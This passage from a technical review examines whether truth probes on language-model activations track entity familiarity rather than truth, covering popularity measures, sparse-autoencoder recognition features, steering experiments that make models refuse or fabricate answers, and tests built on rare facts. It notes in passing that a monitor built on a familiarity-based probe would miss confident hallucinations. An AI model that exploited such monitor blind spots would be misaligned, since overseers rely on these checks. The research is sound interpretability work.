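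Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate training counts directly from a model's weights. They fitted a regression on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, which has different training data. Using the linearity measures, the regression estimated an object's count to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% using only the model's log-probabilities and accuracy, and 31% when always guessing the average. When they fitted the regression on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo-7B, the linearity measures reached 49%, against 41% for both alternatives. The estimates are too unreliable for scoring single items in an audit. For example, "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression estimated 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

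A more direct approach is to ask the model other questions about the entity and record the share it gets right. This measures what the model learned rather than what it might have seen, but it requires several questions with verified answers for each entity. If these include the question whose answer the probe will judge, the familiarity score will contain the label. Researchers who study the model's own recognition signals use similar questions to sort entities into known and unknown.

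Two problems can make an entity look less familiar than it is. First, models may refuse to answer. On one set of hard questions, Li found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the time and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 15%. Second, the reference answers may be wrong. Li checked Wikidata's entries for obscure entities against the web, and about 95% of founding years passed the check but only 25% of headquarters locations did. The locations that failed were often out of date because the company had moved.

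### Obscure facts about famous subjects

All measures of entity popularity give every fact about a subject the same score, and Li's results show how misleading this can be. The table gives each entity group's average recognition rate for questions about the entity's name and for questions about the year it was founded or opened.

| Wikipedia language editions | Questions | Name | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
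| 1–5 | 126 | 0.299 | 0.259 |
| 6–15 | 127 | 0.614 | 0.533 |
| 16 or more | 39 | 0.728 | 0.473 |

Recognition of names kept rising with prominence, but recognition of years didn't rise beyond the middle group. (The apparent fall in the last row could be chance, as that row covers only 39 questions.) Li attributes this to texts mentioning a famous bridge thousands of times but rarely saying when it opened. Recognition also varied with the type of fact. It was higher for the founding years of journals than the number of language editions would predict, perhaps because citations put journal names next to dates, and much lower than predicted for the founding years of towns and other places.

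Page views don't capture such differences between question types, which is another reason for an audit to compare items within each type and to count how often the subject and object appear together.

### Names that several people share

A string count for "Eric Mitchell" includes an AI researcher, a film director and other people. Databases can have similar errors. Li examined four computer scientists who seemed to have many citations but whom models rarely recognized, and in three cases the citations belonged to someone else with the same name. Wikipedia page views avoid this problem if the researcher links each item to the right article, but the model still sees only the name in the sentence.

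Li also found that models recognized researchers with common East Asian names 22.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for those with uniquely spelled names, after controlling for citations. Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Robertson and colleagues make names less ambiguous by adding dates to the question, as in "Robin Williams (1951–2014)". If a researcher adds dates to a probe's statements, every item should have them, since dates that appear only with obscure people would mark those people as obscure.

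### Which measure to use

When the training data is open, it is best to count how often the subject, the object and the pair appear in it, adding up the counts for alternative names. An existing index is enough for a finished model, but studies of earlier checkpoints need counts over the training batches. Page views are still useful for detecting shared names, because a name with a very high count but a rarely read article probably belongs to several people.

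When only a model's weights are open, I'd start with page views for the subject and the object, counted up to the model's training cutoff. The log-probability of each name is a second measure that takes little compute. If verified answers are available, I'd add the model's accuracy on other questions. Researchers can also count subject-object pairs in a public corpus. *LMEnt* found that pair counts remained the best predictor of accuracy for models whose training data went beyond Wikipedia, which suggests that the counts needn't come from a model's exact training set. Because these measures agree only weakly, the familiarity-only baseline should include several of them.

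The two true statements below show why one measure isn't enough. Each score is $\log_{10}(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of page views or documents. Merullo and colleagues report that "Caroline Bright" appears 48 times in GPT-J's training data, so at most 48 documents can contain both her name and her son's. The other counts are invented.

| Statement | Subject's monthly page views | Documents with both names | Page-view score | Document score |
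|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Smith's mother is Caroline Bright | 400,000 | at most 48 | 5.6 | at most 1.7 |
| Menangle Park is in Australia | 400 | 900 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The Will Smith statement is far more familiar than the Menangle Park statement by page views, but less familiar by document counts. If the model has learned both facts, a pure truth probe should give them similar scores. A probe that tracks entity familiarity would score the Will Smith statement higher, while one that tracks fact frequency would score the Menangle Park statement higher. A researcher with only page views could mistake the fact-frequency probe for a truth probe, because it gives a high score to a true statement about an obscure place.

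## Signals inside the model that mark a familiar entity

Page views and document counts estimate familiarity from outside the model, but a truth probe has access only to activations, so it can use familiarity only if the activations contain information about it. Studies of hallucination (fluent text that is false or unsupported) have found such an entity-recognition signal in Gemma, Llama, Claude and several Polish models. A linear probe can detect the signal, which is present before the model starts writing its answer.

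### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. Many interpretability researchers think that a model represents each concept as a direction, and that an activation is the sum of a few of these directions. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, to recover these directions.

The autoencoder has a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, with more directions than there are numbers in the vector. Given an activation $x$, it computes a strength $z_j$ for each direction and sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. It then rebuilds the activation from the directions that remain, plus a fixed offset $b$:

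$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Training minimizes the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty for using many directions:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of non-zero } z_j),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers call each direction a feature, and they work out what it represents by looking at the text on which its strength is above zero.

Unlike a truth probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns directions that help reconstruct the model's activations on ordinary text, so these directions can't be artefacts of a badly balanced set of true and false statements. Researchers do use labels afterwards to find relevant features, and bad labels can lead them to the wrong ones.

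### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that separate entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, because sparse autoencoders already existed for every layer.

They first took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete sentences with facts about each. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They concede that the labels contain errors, because a model can guess a fact about an entity it has never seen or miss the particular facts tested. Still, "known" here means that the model has learned something about the entity, not just seen its name.

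Next they recorded the activations at the last token of each entity's name. For each feature $j$, they computed the fraction of known entities on which it was active, $f_j^{\text{known}}$, and the same fraction for unknown entities, $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$. The separation scores are the differences:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}.$$

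A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones has a known score $s$ of 0.85, the difference between the two rates. As an on/off detector, the feature has an AUROC of $0.5 + s/2$, or about 0.93.

Some features were active almost only on one group. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the scores of the best features rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26, and then levelled off.

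A feature could separate famous basketball players from obscure ones and be useless for songs. Ferrando and colleagues therefore computed the score separately for the four types of entity, took the lowest of the four, and kept the feature whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The two winners, one for known and one for unknown entities, worked across all four types:

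| Type | The known-entity feature is active on | The unknown-entity feature is active on |
|---|---|---|
| Player | LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| City | San Francisco | Anthon |
| Film | 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men |
| Song | Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine |

The last two rows show that the features don't just respond to common words, since "20 Angry Men" is as ordinary a phrase as the real title. The unknown-entity feature was also active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 song titles released after August 2024, which the models should not have seen. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

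### What happens when researchers change the signal

These features could merely accompany familiarity without affecting what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j.$$

Without steering, the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model refused some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model then invented an answer about the non-existent player Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

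The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself. Adding a vector that large shows what the direction can do, but the model may never use the direction that strongly by itself. For better evidence about normal operation, Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights in a second experiment so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

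The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had been through pretraining but not the chat training that teaches a model to refuse. Their directions still controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the signal develops during pretraining and that chat training then connects it to refusals. If so, a model that never refuses can also have the signal.

The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts, which depends on attention heads copying information from one token to another. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the whole name into its last token, and later heads copy facts about the entity from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that two later heads, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities,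 and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

A truth probe can therefore pick up familiarity in a second way. Even if a probe at the last token doesn't detect the recognition feature, it could detect how much information the later heads have brought there.

### Features that predict wrong answers

Recognizing an entity doesn't guarantee a correct answer about it, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors. They used chat models, dropped every question the model refused, and recorded activations at the tokens between the question and the answer. They compared each feature's average strength before correct and wrong answers, relative to the spread within each group. As before, they preferred features that worked for every type of entity.

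The best feature in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model predicted errors on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it was active where information was missing, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a game whose platforms had not been announced. The test left out questions about basketball players because the model refused almost all of them.

An AUROC of 0.73 is far from reliable, and familiarity may still account for some of it. Removing refusals does not balance familiarity between the remaining right and wrong answers, so the wrong ones could still be mostly about less familiar films and songs.

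### The default refusal in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, found by tracing which features affect which others while the model answers a question. By default, whatever the question, one group of features is active and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. When the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a known-entity feature suppresses this group and the model answers. For the unknown name "Michael Batkin", the group stays active and the model declines.

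The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Claude consistently replied that he plays chess. Suppressing the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features had the same effect.

The same error can happen without intervention. If Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the known-entity feature may still suppress the refusal, and Claude then makes up a plausible answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a blog review of the technical paper of that name, gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as a possible example.

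These hallucinations are the worst case for a truth probe that depends on familiarity, because the entity signal is high but the answer is wrong. A monitor built on such a probe would pass the answers that the model's own safeguard had already let through.

Anthropic acknowledges that, even for short prompts, its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The interventions make the refusal circuit more credible than tracing alone would, but they don't show how often misfires cause hallucinations in ordinary use.

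### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

Ferrando and colleagues found their recognition features at the entity's last token. Truth probes usually read the end of the text, so it matters whether the signal is still there several tokens later. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured this signal at the last token of the question in four Bielik models, which are Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters.

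Each prompt asked in Polish who or what something was and requested a one-sentence answer. The subjects were athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented names that look Polish, for a total of 504 prompts per model.

Brzezinka tried two kinds of detector. One was a logistic regression probe trained on labels, and the other measured how concentrated a layer's activity was, which needed no labels for training. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its share of the total activity is $p_i = a_i^2 / \sum_k a_k^2$, and the concentration is $\sum_i p_i^2$. This equals $1/n$ when $n$ neurons share the activity equally, so a higher value means that fewer neurons account for most of the activity. A second version used the entropy of the same shares. Both concentration measures are crude because they reduce thousands of activations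 to one number, but the better of the two separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 in every group and model. The probe reached 0.99 to 1.00.

For each athlete, Brzezinka also sampled five answers and had another language model grade them. The strict grading required all five answers to be fully correct, and the lenient grading tolerated omissions.

| Model | Famous vs invented, concentration measures | Famous vs invented, probe | Famous athletes all correct, strict (of 42) | Same, lenient (of 42) |
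|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The familiarity signal is already near its maximum in the smallest model, which got no athlete fully right under the strict grading. That score is partly due to the grader, which also failed answers that the length limit had cut off.

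Each AUROC in the table is the highest across many layers, which inflates it somewhat. Brzezinka repeated the whole selection with shuffled labels, and in 95% of runs the best score stayed below about 0.70 to 0.74. Choosing the layer on half the athletes and testing on the other half still gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99. The signal is therefore real, although the best layer for the concentration measures changed with how Brzezinka clipped extreme activations.

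Invented names could also differ from real ones in spelling, but spelling alone can't explain the result, because famous and obscure real athletes were just as easy to separate, at 0.97 to 1.00. However, the concentration measures also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, even though the models presumably have little information about either. Some of the contrast with invented names therefore comes from the names themselves. The signal also carried over between types of entity. Probes that Brzezinka trained on one group and tested on another averaged 0.92 to 0.99, with the largest drops where the question wording also changed.

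Correctness was much harder to detect. Brzezinka used a probe on famous athletes only, trying to separate those the model answered correctly about from those it made things up about. Eight combinations of model and grading threshold had at least eight athletes in each group. Across these, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and in three it was no higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. With only 42 athletes, even the 0.93 is suggestive at best.

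### How familiarity alone can look like error detection

The same data show what happens when a researcher tests on famous and unfamiliar people together. The 11B model passed the strict grading for 19 athletes, all of them famous. If every obscure or invented athlete counts as an error, there are 107 errors, of which 23 are about famous athletes and 84 are not. A detector that outputs 1 for famous and 0 for everyone else ranks a correct case above 84 of the errors and ties with the other 23. Its AUROC is

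$$\frac{84 + 23/2}{107} \approx 0.89,$$

although it can't tell a correct answer about a famous athlete from an invented one.

Semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.87 at finding errors across all the athletes with the 11B model. Brzezinka treats this as a success where the concentration measures fail. It may be one, but a detector based only on which athletes were famous would have scored slightly higher. The same is true for the 4.5B and 7B models.

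The Bielik models have a strong familiarity signal, but they almost never refused or hedged. In 2,520 answers about athletes, a grader found two refusals and one hedged reply. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has no familiarity signal for a probe to detect.

### Is the signal graded?

Famous and invented entities are easy to tell apart, but most entities in real data fall somewhere in between. A second preprint, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested twelve models on 1,440 Polish entities. Each of the same four groups had 300 real entities, 30 from each of ten bands of Polish Wikipedia page views, and 60 invented ones. The models came from four families. Bielik models are Polish from the start, PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual.

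For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to distinguish entities in the three highest popularity bands from invented names. She or he then computed the rank correlation between the probe's score for each real entity and the logarithm of its page views. The average correlation was 0.35 to 0.57 for the Bielik models and 0.28 to 0.36 for PLLuM. It was at most 0.11 for Gemma-4 and Qwen3, where the probe's score barely changed from the lowest to the highest popularity band.

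Polish training, rather than model size, seems to cause the difference. Qwen3's correlation stayed between about 0 and 0.11 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Two PLLuM models have the same architecture and size as the models they started from, but the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This is good evidence for those two pairs, though the wider pattern is based on only four model families.

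Part of the correlation is built in because the probe was trained on popular entities. That doesn't explain the gap between model families, since Brzezinka trained every probe the same way. A likelier explanation is that page views in a single language, here Polish, are a poor measure of what was in the training data of Gemma-4 and Qwen3. The flat result therefore doesn't show that these models lack a graded signal for familiar entities.

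The largest model in each family still separated real names from invented ones:

| Model | Rank correlation with page views | AUROC, real vs invented | AUROC, predicting wrong answers about real entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

A classifier given only the letters of each name scored up to 0.79 at telling real entities from invented ones, so the probes do better than spelling alone, but not by a wide margin. The probe in the last column was trained only to tell real entities from invented ones, without any answers, yet it also predicted errors.

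Qwen3's 0.91 in that column depends on very few cases, because the model was mostly right about only 7 of 240 entities. Gemma-4 often refused to answer, mostly about unfamiliar entities, and the grader marked about 88% of its refusals as correct, which pushed its AUROC below 0.5. Bielik's result is the most trustworthy of the four because the model never refused and had a reasonable number of correct answers.

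Brzezinka also checked whether familiarity predicts errors better than popularity does. Adding the familiarity score improved a regression that already contained page views and entity type, with $p = 0.013$ for Bielik-11B and $p < 0.001$ for Qwen3-14B. So the probe contains information about errors that page views lack. That information need not be about truth, because the probe may just measure familiarity better than page views do. The $p$-values also don't measure the size of the improvement.

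Both preprints have a single author, and the second was still under review. Language models graded all the answers. In the second study, a model from a different company agreed with the original grader on 90% of a sample of answers, but no person checked the grades.

### Steering familiarity in Gemma-4

Brzezinka could steer only Gemma-4-12B towards or away from refusing, because no other model refused without intervention. The test used the 126 athletes from the first study. Brzezinka subtracted the mean activation for obscure and invented athletes from the mean for famous ones at layer 30, then added or subtracted the resulting direction at every position while the model wrote its answer.

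When Brzezinka pushed activations for famous athletes towards "unfamiliar", the refusal rate rose from 24% to 100%. Pushing activations for obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered their refusal rate from 73% to zero, and the model invented fluent biographies instead. The largest push was about 39% of the activation's length, and a push of 13% was enough to stop the refusals. Ferrando and colleagues used much larger pushes.

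Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal, but they garbled the text, so they are a weak control. They show that the familiarity direction differs from arbitrary directions, but not whether another meaningful direction would also produce refusals. Brzezinka also computed the direction from the same athletes used in the test. The direction separated famous from unfamiliar athletes about as well on athletes held out from the calculation (0.800 against 0.802), but Brzezinka didn't repeat the steering on them.

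Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushed activations in Qwen3-1.7B away from a refusal direction. Refusals mostly turned into wrong answers, while answers that were already correct stayed correct. This is consistent with a signal that controls whether the model attempts an answer, independently of whether the fact is available to it.

Kazei also compared probes at the last token of the question with classifiers given only the question's text. For Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less, and the probe was 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was 21 to 25 points better on balanced samples from PopQA and another question set, and it kept most of its advantage over guessing when trained on one set and tested on another. Correctness signals seem to differ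 between models. Some of the Llama probe's advantage could also come from familiarity, since a text classifier has little information about fame.

### Why a truth probe would learn this signal

Familiarity is easier to detect than correctness in most of these experiments. In the invented data from the first section, 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones are about famous subjects, so a probe that detected only fame could classify 80% of the answers correctly.

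Suppose that the activations reveal fame perfectly, which is nearly true of Brzezinka's famous and obscure athletes. Suppose they also contain a noisy truth signal that would reach an AUROC of 0.73 among equally famous subjects, matching Ferrando and colleagues' error feature. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of fame, the best possible classifier adds the evidence from the two signals as log odds. A famous subject raises the log odds of a right answer by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and an obscure one lowers them by the same amount, a gap of 2.77. The average difference in log odds that the truth signal provides between right and wrong answers is only 0.75.

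| True items against false items | AUROC of the best classifier |
|---|---|
| Famous-true against rare-false | 1.00 |
| Famous-true against famous-false | 0.73 |
| Rare-true against rare-false | 0.73 |
| Rare-true against famous-false | 0.05 |
| All pairs together | 0.87 |

The truth signal raises the probe's overall AUROC from 0.80, the familiarity-only baseline, to 0.87. The probe still ranks a famous falsehood above a rare truth 95% of the time. No classifier could do better on these data, and more examples with the same imbalance would not help.

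Balanced statements, such as Marks and Tegmark's about cities, keep the recognition signal from raising the AUROC. The signal can still add noise to the scores, because a famous city may score higher than an obscure one whether the statement is true or false. Fame can also affect scores because popular subjects can produce longer activation vectors.

The timing of the signal suggests a simple check for probes on a model's own answers. A researcher can train a second probe at the last token of the question, before the model answers, and compare it with the probe trained on the finished answer. If the two score about the same, the original probe's score is weak evidence that it evaluates the answer. The question probe doesn't measure only familiarity, though. The activation at the end of the question already determines the first word of the answer, so it may also contain information about how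 strongly the model favours one answer over others.

Because the signal is close to linear, a researcher can also estimate its direction and remove it from a probe. With Brzezinka's data, the researcher should estimate the direction from famous and obscure real names, because a direction estimated from famous and invented names would partly reflect differences in spelling.

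## Testing with rare but true facts

If the model has learned both facts, a probe that tracks familiarity should score "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" below "Casablanca is in Morocco", and a probe that tracks truth should not. A researcher can test for this difference in a trained probe using true and false statements about subjects of varying fame. Most of the effort goes into keeping everything else constant and checking that the model knows the obscure facts.

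### Building the test

1. Choose one relation (a type of fact, such as a book's author) that is hard to guess and has a single answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sorted 24 relations by these two criteria and used four: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They count the country a place is in as easy to guess, so "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" is a good illustration but would make a poor test item.

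2. Sort the subjects into popularity bands, using any of the measures already described, and sample the same number from each. A random sample would contain almost no famous subjects, since *LMEnt* puts 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities outside its most-linked group. When Giordano and Razniewski cut their sample at 20 and 50 Wikidata statements, 62% of entities fell in the lowest band and 5% in the highest.

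3. Write a true and a false statement about every subject, with the same template throughout. The false object should be a plausible wrong answer of the right type. Gekhman and colleagues got theirs by sampling from the model at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, until it gave a wrong answer. Like the harder falsehoods of Servedio and colleagues, these make it less likely that a probe learns likelihood instead of correctness.

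4. Check that the model knows each fact, and set aside the ones it doesn't.

5. Run the probe on the rest without retraining it, and compare the bands.

### Reading the scores

The average score of the true statements and the within-stratum AUROC both matter in each band. The within-stratum AUROC is computed only among items of similar familiarity, here the items of a single band. A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

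| Average score of rare truths | AUROC in the rare band | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as famous truths | As high as in the famous band | The probe tracks truth in both bands |
| Lower | As high as in the famous band | The probe tracks truth, but familiarity shifts its scores |
| Lower | Near 0.5, though high in the famous band | The probe's truth signal doesn't carry over to rare facts |
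| Lower | Near 0.5, as in every band | The probe tracks familiarity and not truth |

In the second row, the harm depends on how large the shift is compared with the gap between famous truths and famous falsehoods. Suppose famous truths score 3 on average, famous falsehoods 1, and rare truths 1.5. The shift is 1.5 and the gap is 2, so rare truths still score above famous falsehoods on average, but a cut-off halfway between 3 and 1 would reject most rare truths. If the shift were larger than the gap, the average famous falsehood would outscore the average rare truth.

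The result in the third row has two possible causes. The probe may have learned a direction that works only for famous subjects, or the model may have no linear truth signal for rare facts. Training a new probe on rare facts alone helps tell these apart. If the new probe works, the signal was there and the original probe did not detect it.

*SpanUQ* (2026) reports its detector's results by popularity band, although the detector estimates how uncertain a model is about parts of a biography, not whether a statement is true. The detector reads the hidden states of Qwen3-14B. Its AUROC was 0.937 for people with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, less than two points lower than for more popular people. The test set was balanced by uncertainty, so average uncertainty was similar in every band (0.29 to 0.32). In the unbalanced training data, it was 0.48 for the least popular people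 and 0.16 for the most popular, so a detector that used only fame would have scored well above chance on data like that.

A band of "fewer than 10,000 views" mixes people with 5 views and people with 9,000. Using each subject in one true and one false statement gives both sets the same mix of popularity. Small samples are harder to fix. With 100 true and 100 false statements in a band, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of less than about 0.09 between two bands could be chance.

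### Why the model must know the fact

If a model never learned a fact, as with Tiztoutine in the first section, a low score on that fact is not a fault in the probe. Models learn fewer facts about obscure subjects, so a perfect truth probe would look less accurate in the rare band even if familiarity had no effect on it.

A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a perfect probe ranks every truth the model knows at the top, every falsehood it can recognize at the bottom, and everything else at random in between. If the model knows a fraction $q$ of the facts, the probe is reduced to guessing only for pairs where the model knows neither fact. These are $(1-q)^2$ of all pairs, and the probe gets half of them right, so

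$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2.$$

Suppose also that the model knows 60% of the famous facts and 10% of the obscure ones. A knowledge check keeps the facts the model knows and those it guesses correctly. The table gives the AUROC of the perfect probe.

| Band | No knowledge check | Check, 25% of guesses right | Check, 1% of guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
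| Obscure | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Without the check, the probe appears to fail on obscure subjects. With a relation that is easy to guess, the check removes only part of the problem, because about 70% of the obscure facts that pass are lucky guesses. With a relation that is hard to guess, the false alarm disappears. (The calculation treats a lucky guess as containing no truth signal at all, which is probably a little too harsh.)

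Language models often lack the answers to questions about obscure subjects. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B got wrong while assigning their answer a probability of at least 95%. On PopQA, which mostly covers obscure subjects, the correct answer typically ranked 42nd among Mistral's candidate tokens and 16th among Qwen's. It fell outside the top 100 in about 35% of cases for Mistral and 19% for Qwen. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known subjects, it did so in less than 8.3% of cases. A probe that fails to flag such an error on PopQA may miss it because the model lacks the correct answer.

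*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) collects facts that only a handful of web documents support, and tests whether a model can recall a fact at all before testing whether it can recover every account of it. Its items come from disagreements between sources, though, so they'd be a poor choice for a truth probe, which needs one undisputed answer. Wrong reference answers distort results much as a model's ignorance does, and Li found errors in Wikidata, which is a reason to confirm rare facts in a second source.

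The rare facts that pass the check are also unlikely to be typical. If the model knows only 5% of the least popular facts, as LLaMA-3-8B did in the page-view study from the first section, finding 200 known ones takes about 4,000 questions. Some of those 200 probably appear in many documents even though few people look up their subjects, like Menangle Park being in Australia. If the rare facts that pass have the same document counts as the famous facts, the test can still detect entity familiarity but is no longer much use for studying fact frequency.

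### Knowledge that a model holds but doesn't state

The obvious check is to ask the model the question and see whether it answers correctly. Gekhman and colleagues found that this misses a good deal of knowledge. They define knowledge through ranking. For a question $q$, take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $\Omega$ be the set of these pairs. If $S$ is any method of scoring answers, the model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs that $S$ ranks correctly:

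$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

This is close to an AUROC computed within a single question. Since the subject is the same in every pair, its familiarity can't affect the result, but the familiarity of the answers still can.

They applied the definition to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with about 1,700 questions. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it. They compared a linear probe on the model's activations with three scoring methods that use only its output probabilities. The probe gave the highest $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama).

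In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave BMW a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW has an engine called the B58. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked it first.

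Chance can't explain the 9%. For the questions about spouses, the counts in the paper imply more than 200 different answers per question, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 1% of the time. But the probe may have used other clues, such as the word "Volvo" in the question about the bus. The correct answers in the probe's training data also exactly matched the reference wording, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, so the probe could have learned to prefer cleanly written names. The result is good evidence that output checks underestimate knowledge, but the 9% may be too high.

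The check that a model knows a rare fact can't use the probe under test, or any probe trained on similar data, because the test would then discard every rare fact on which the probe fails. It should rely on the model's output. Gekhman and colleagues found more knowledge in every setting they tried when they asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and measured the probability of "correct" than when they measured the probability of generating the answer. The researcher can require the model to rate the true answer above several wrong ones about the same subject, so that a tendency to accept familiar names doesn't count as knowledge.

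Exact-match grading recovered only 19% to 40% of the correct answers among the samples, depending on the relation. Most of the answers it missed were different phrasings of the right name. It would miss a smaller share of a model's usual answers, but obscure people and companies often have several names, so a list of aliases or a language-model grader is still worth using.

Facts that fail the check are also useful as a control, because a truth probe should score near 0.5 on facts the model never learned. If it scores clearly higher, either the model encodes facts that its answers don't show, or the probe is using another cue, such as a surname that suggests a nationality.

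Gekhman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. When a researcher trains a probe on a model's own answers, the correct ones mostly come from questions the model knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to detect whether the model knows the answer rather than whether the given answer is right. They avoid this by training only on questions the model answers correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. They didn't test whether a probe trained on both known and unknown questions would have done worse.

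### When the wording is unfamiliar

The test keeps the wording fixed because changes in wording alone can severely degrade a probe's performance. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They separated true from false statements in three ways. Two were classifiers on the activations, one linear and one a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. The third, P(True), compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options "correct" and "incorrect" when shown a statement.

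They altered the statements without changing the underlying facts. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, negated the statements (which reverses their truth value), changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. For each version, they measured the average perplexity of the statements and the AUROC of each method.

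All three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's plain true-false statements. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of that decline for the same model, with more negative values meaning a faster fall.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true-false statements | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
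| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the linear and neural-network values for the plain statements and gives −0.47 instead of −0.46 for TruthfulQA. One passage gives much shallower MMLU slopes, −0.53 for the neural-network probe and −0.59 for P(True). Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so the numbers are better for ranking datasets than for estimating how many points AUROC drops per typo.

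The decline wasn't universal. On the plain statements, the neural-network probe's slope was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53) and nearly flat for Gemma-3 4B (−0.07). On MMLU, that probe's slopes for the Gemma models were slightly positive, with errors at least as large as the slopes. Seven of the eight linear-probe slopes for Gemma were exactly 0.00 with an error of 0.00. These probes may never have learned to separate the statements, in which case their flat slopes aren't evidence of robustness.

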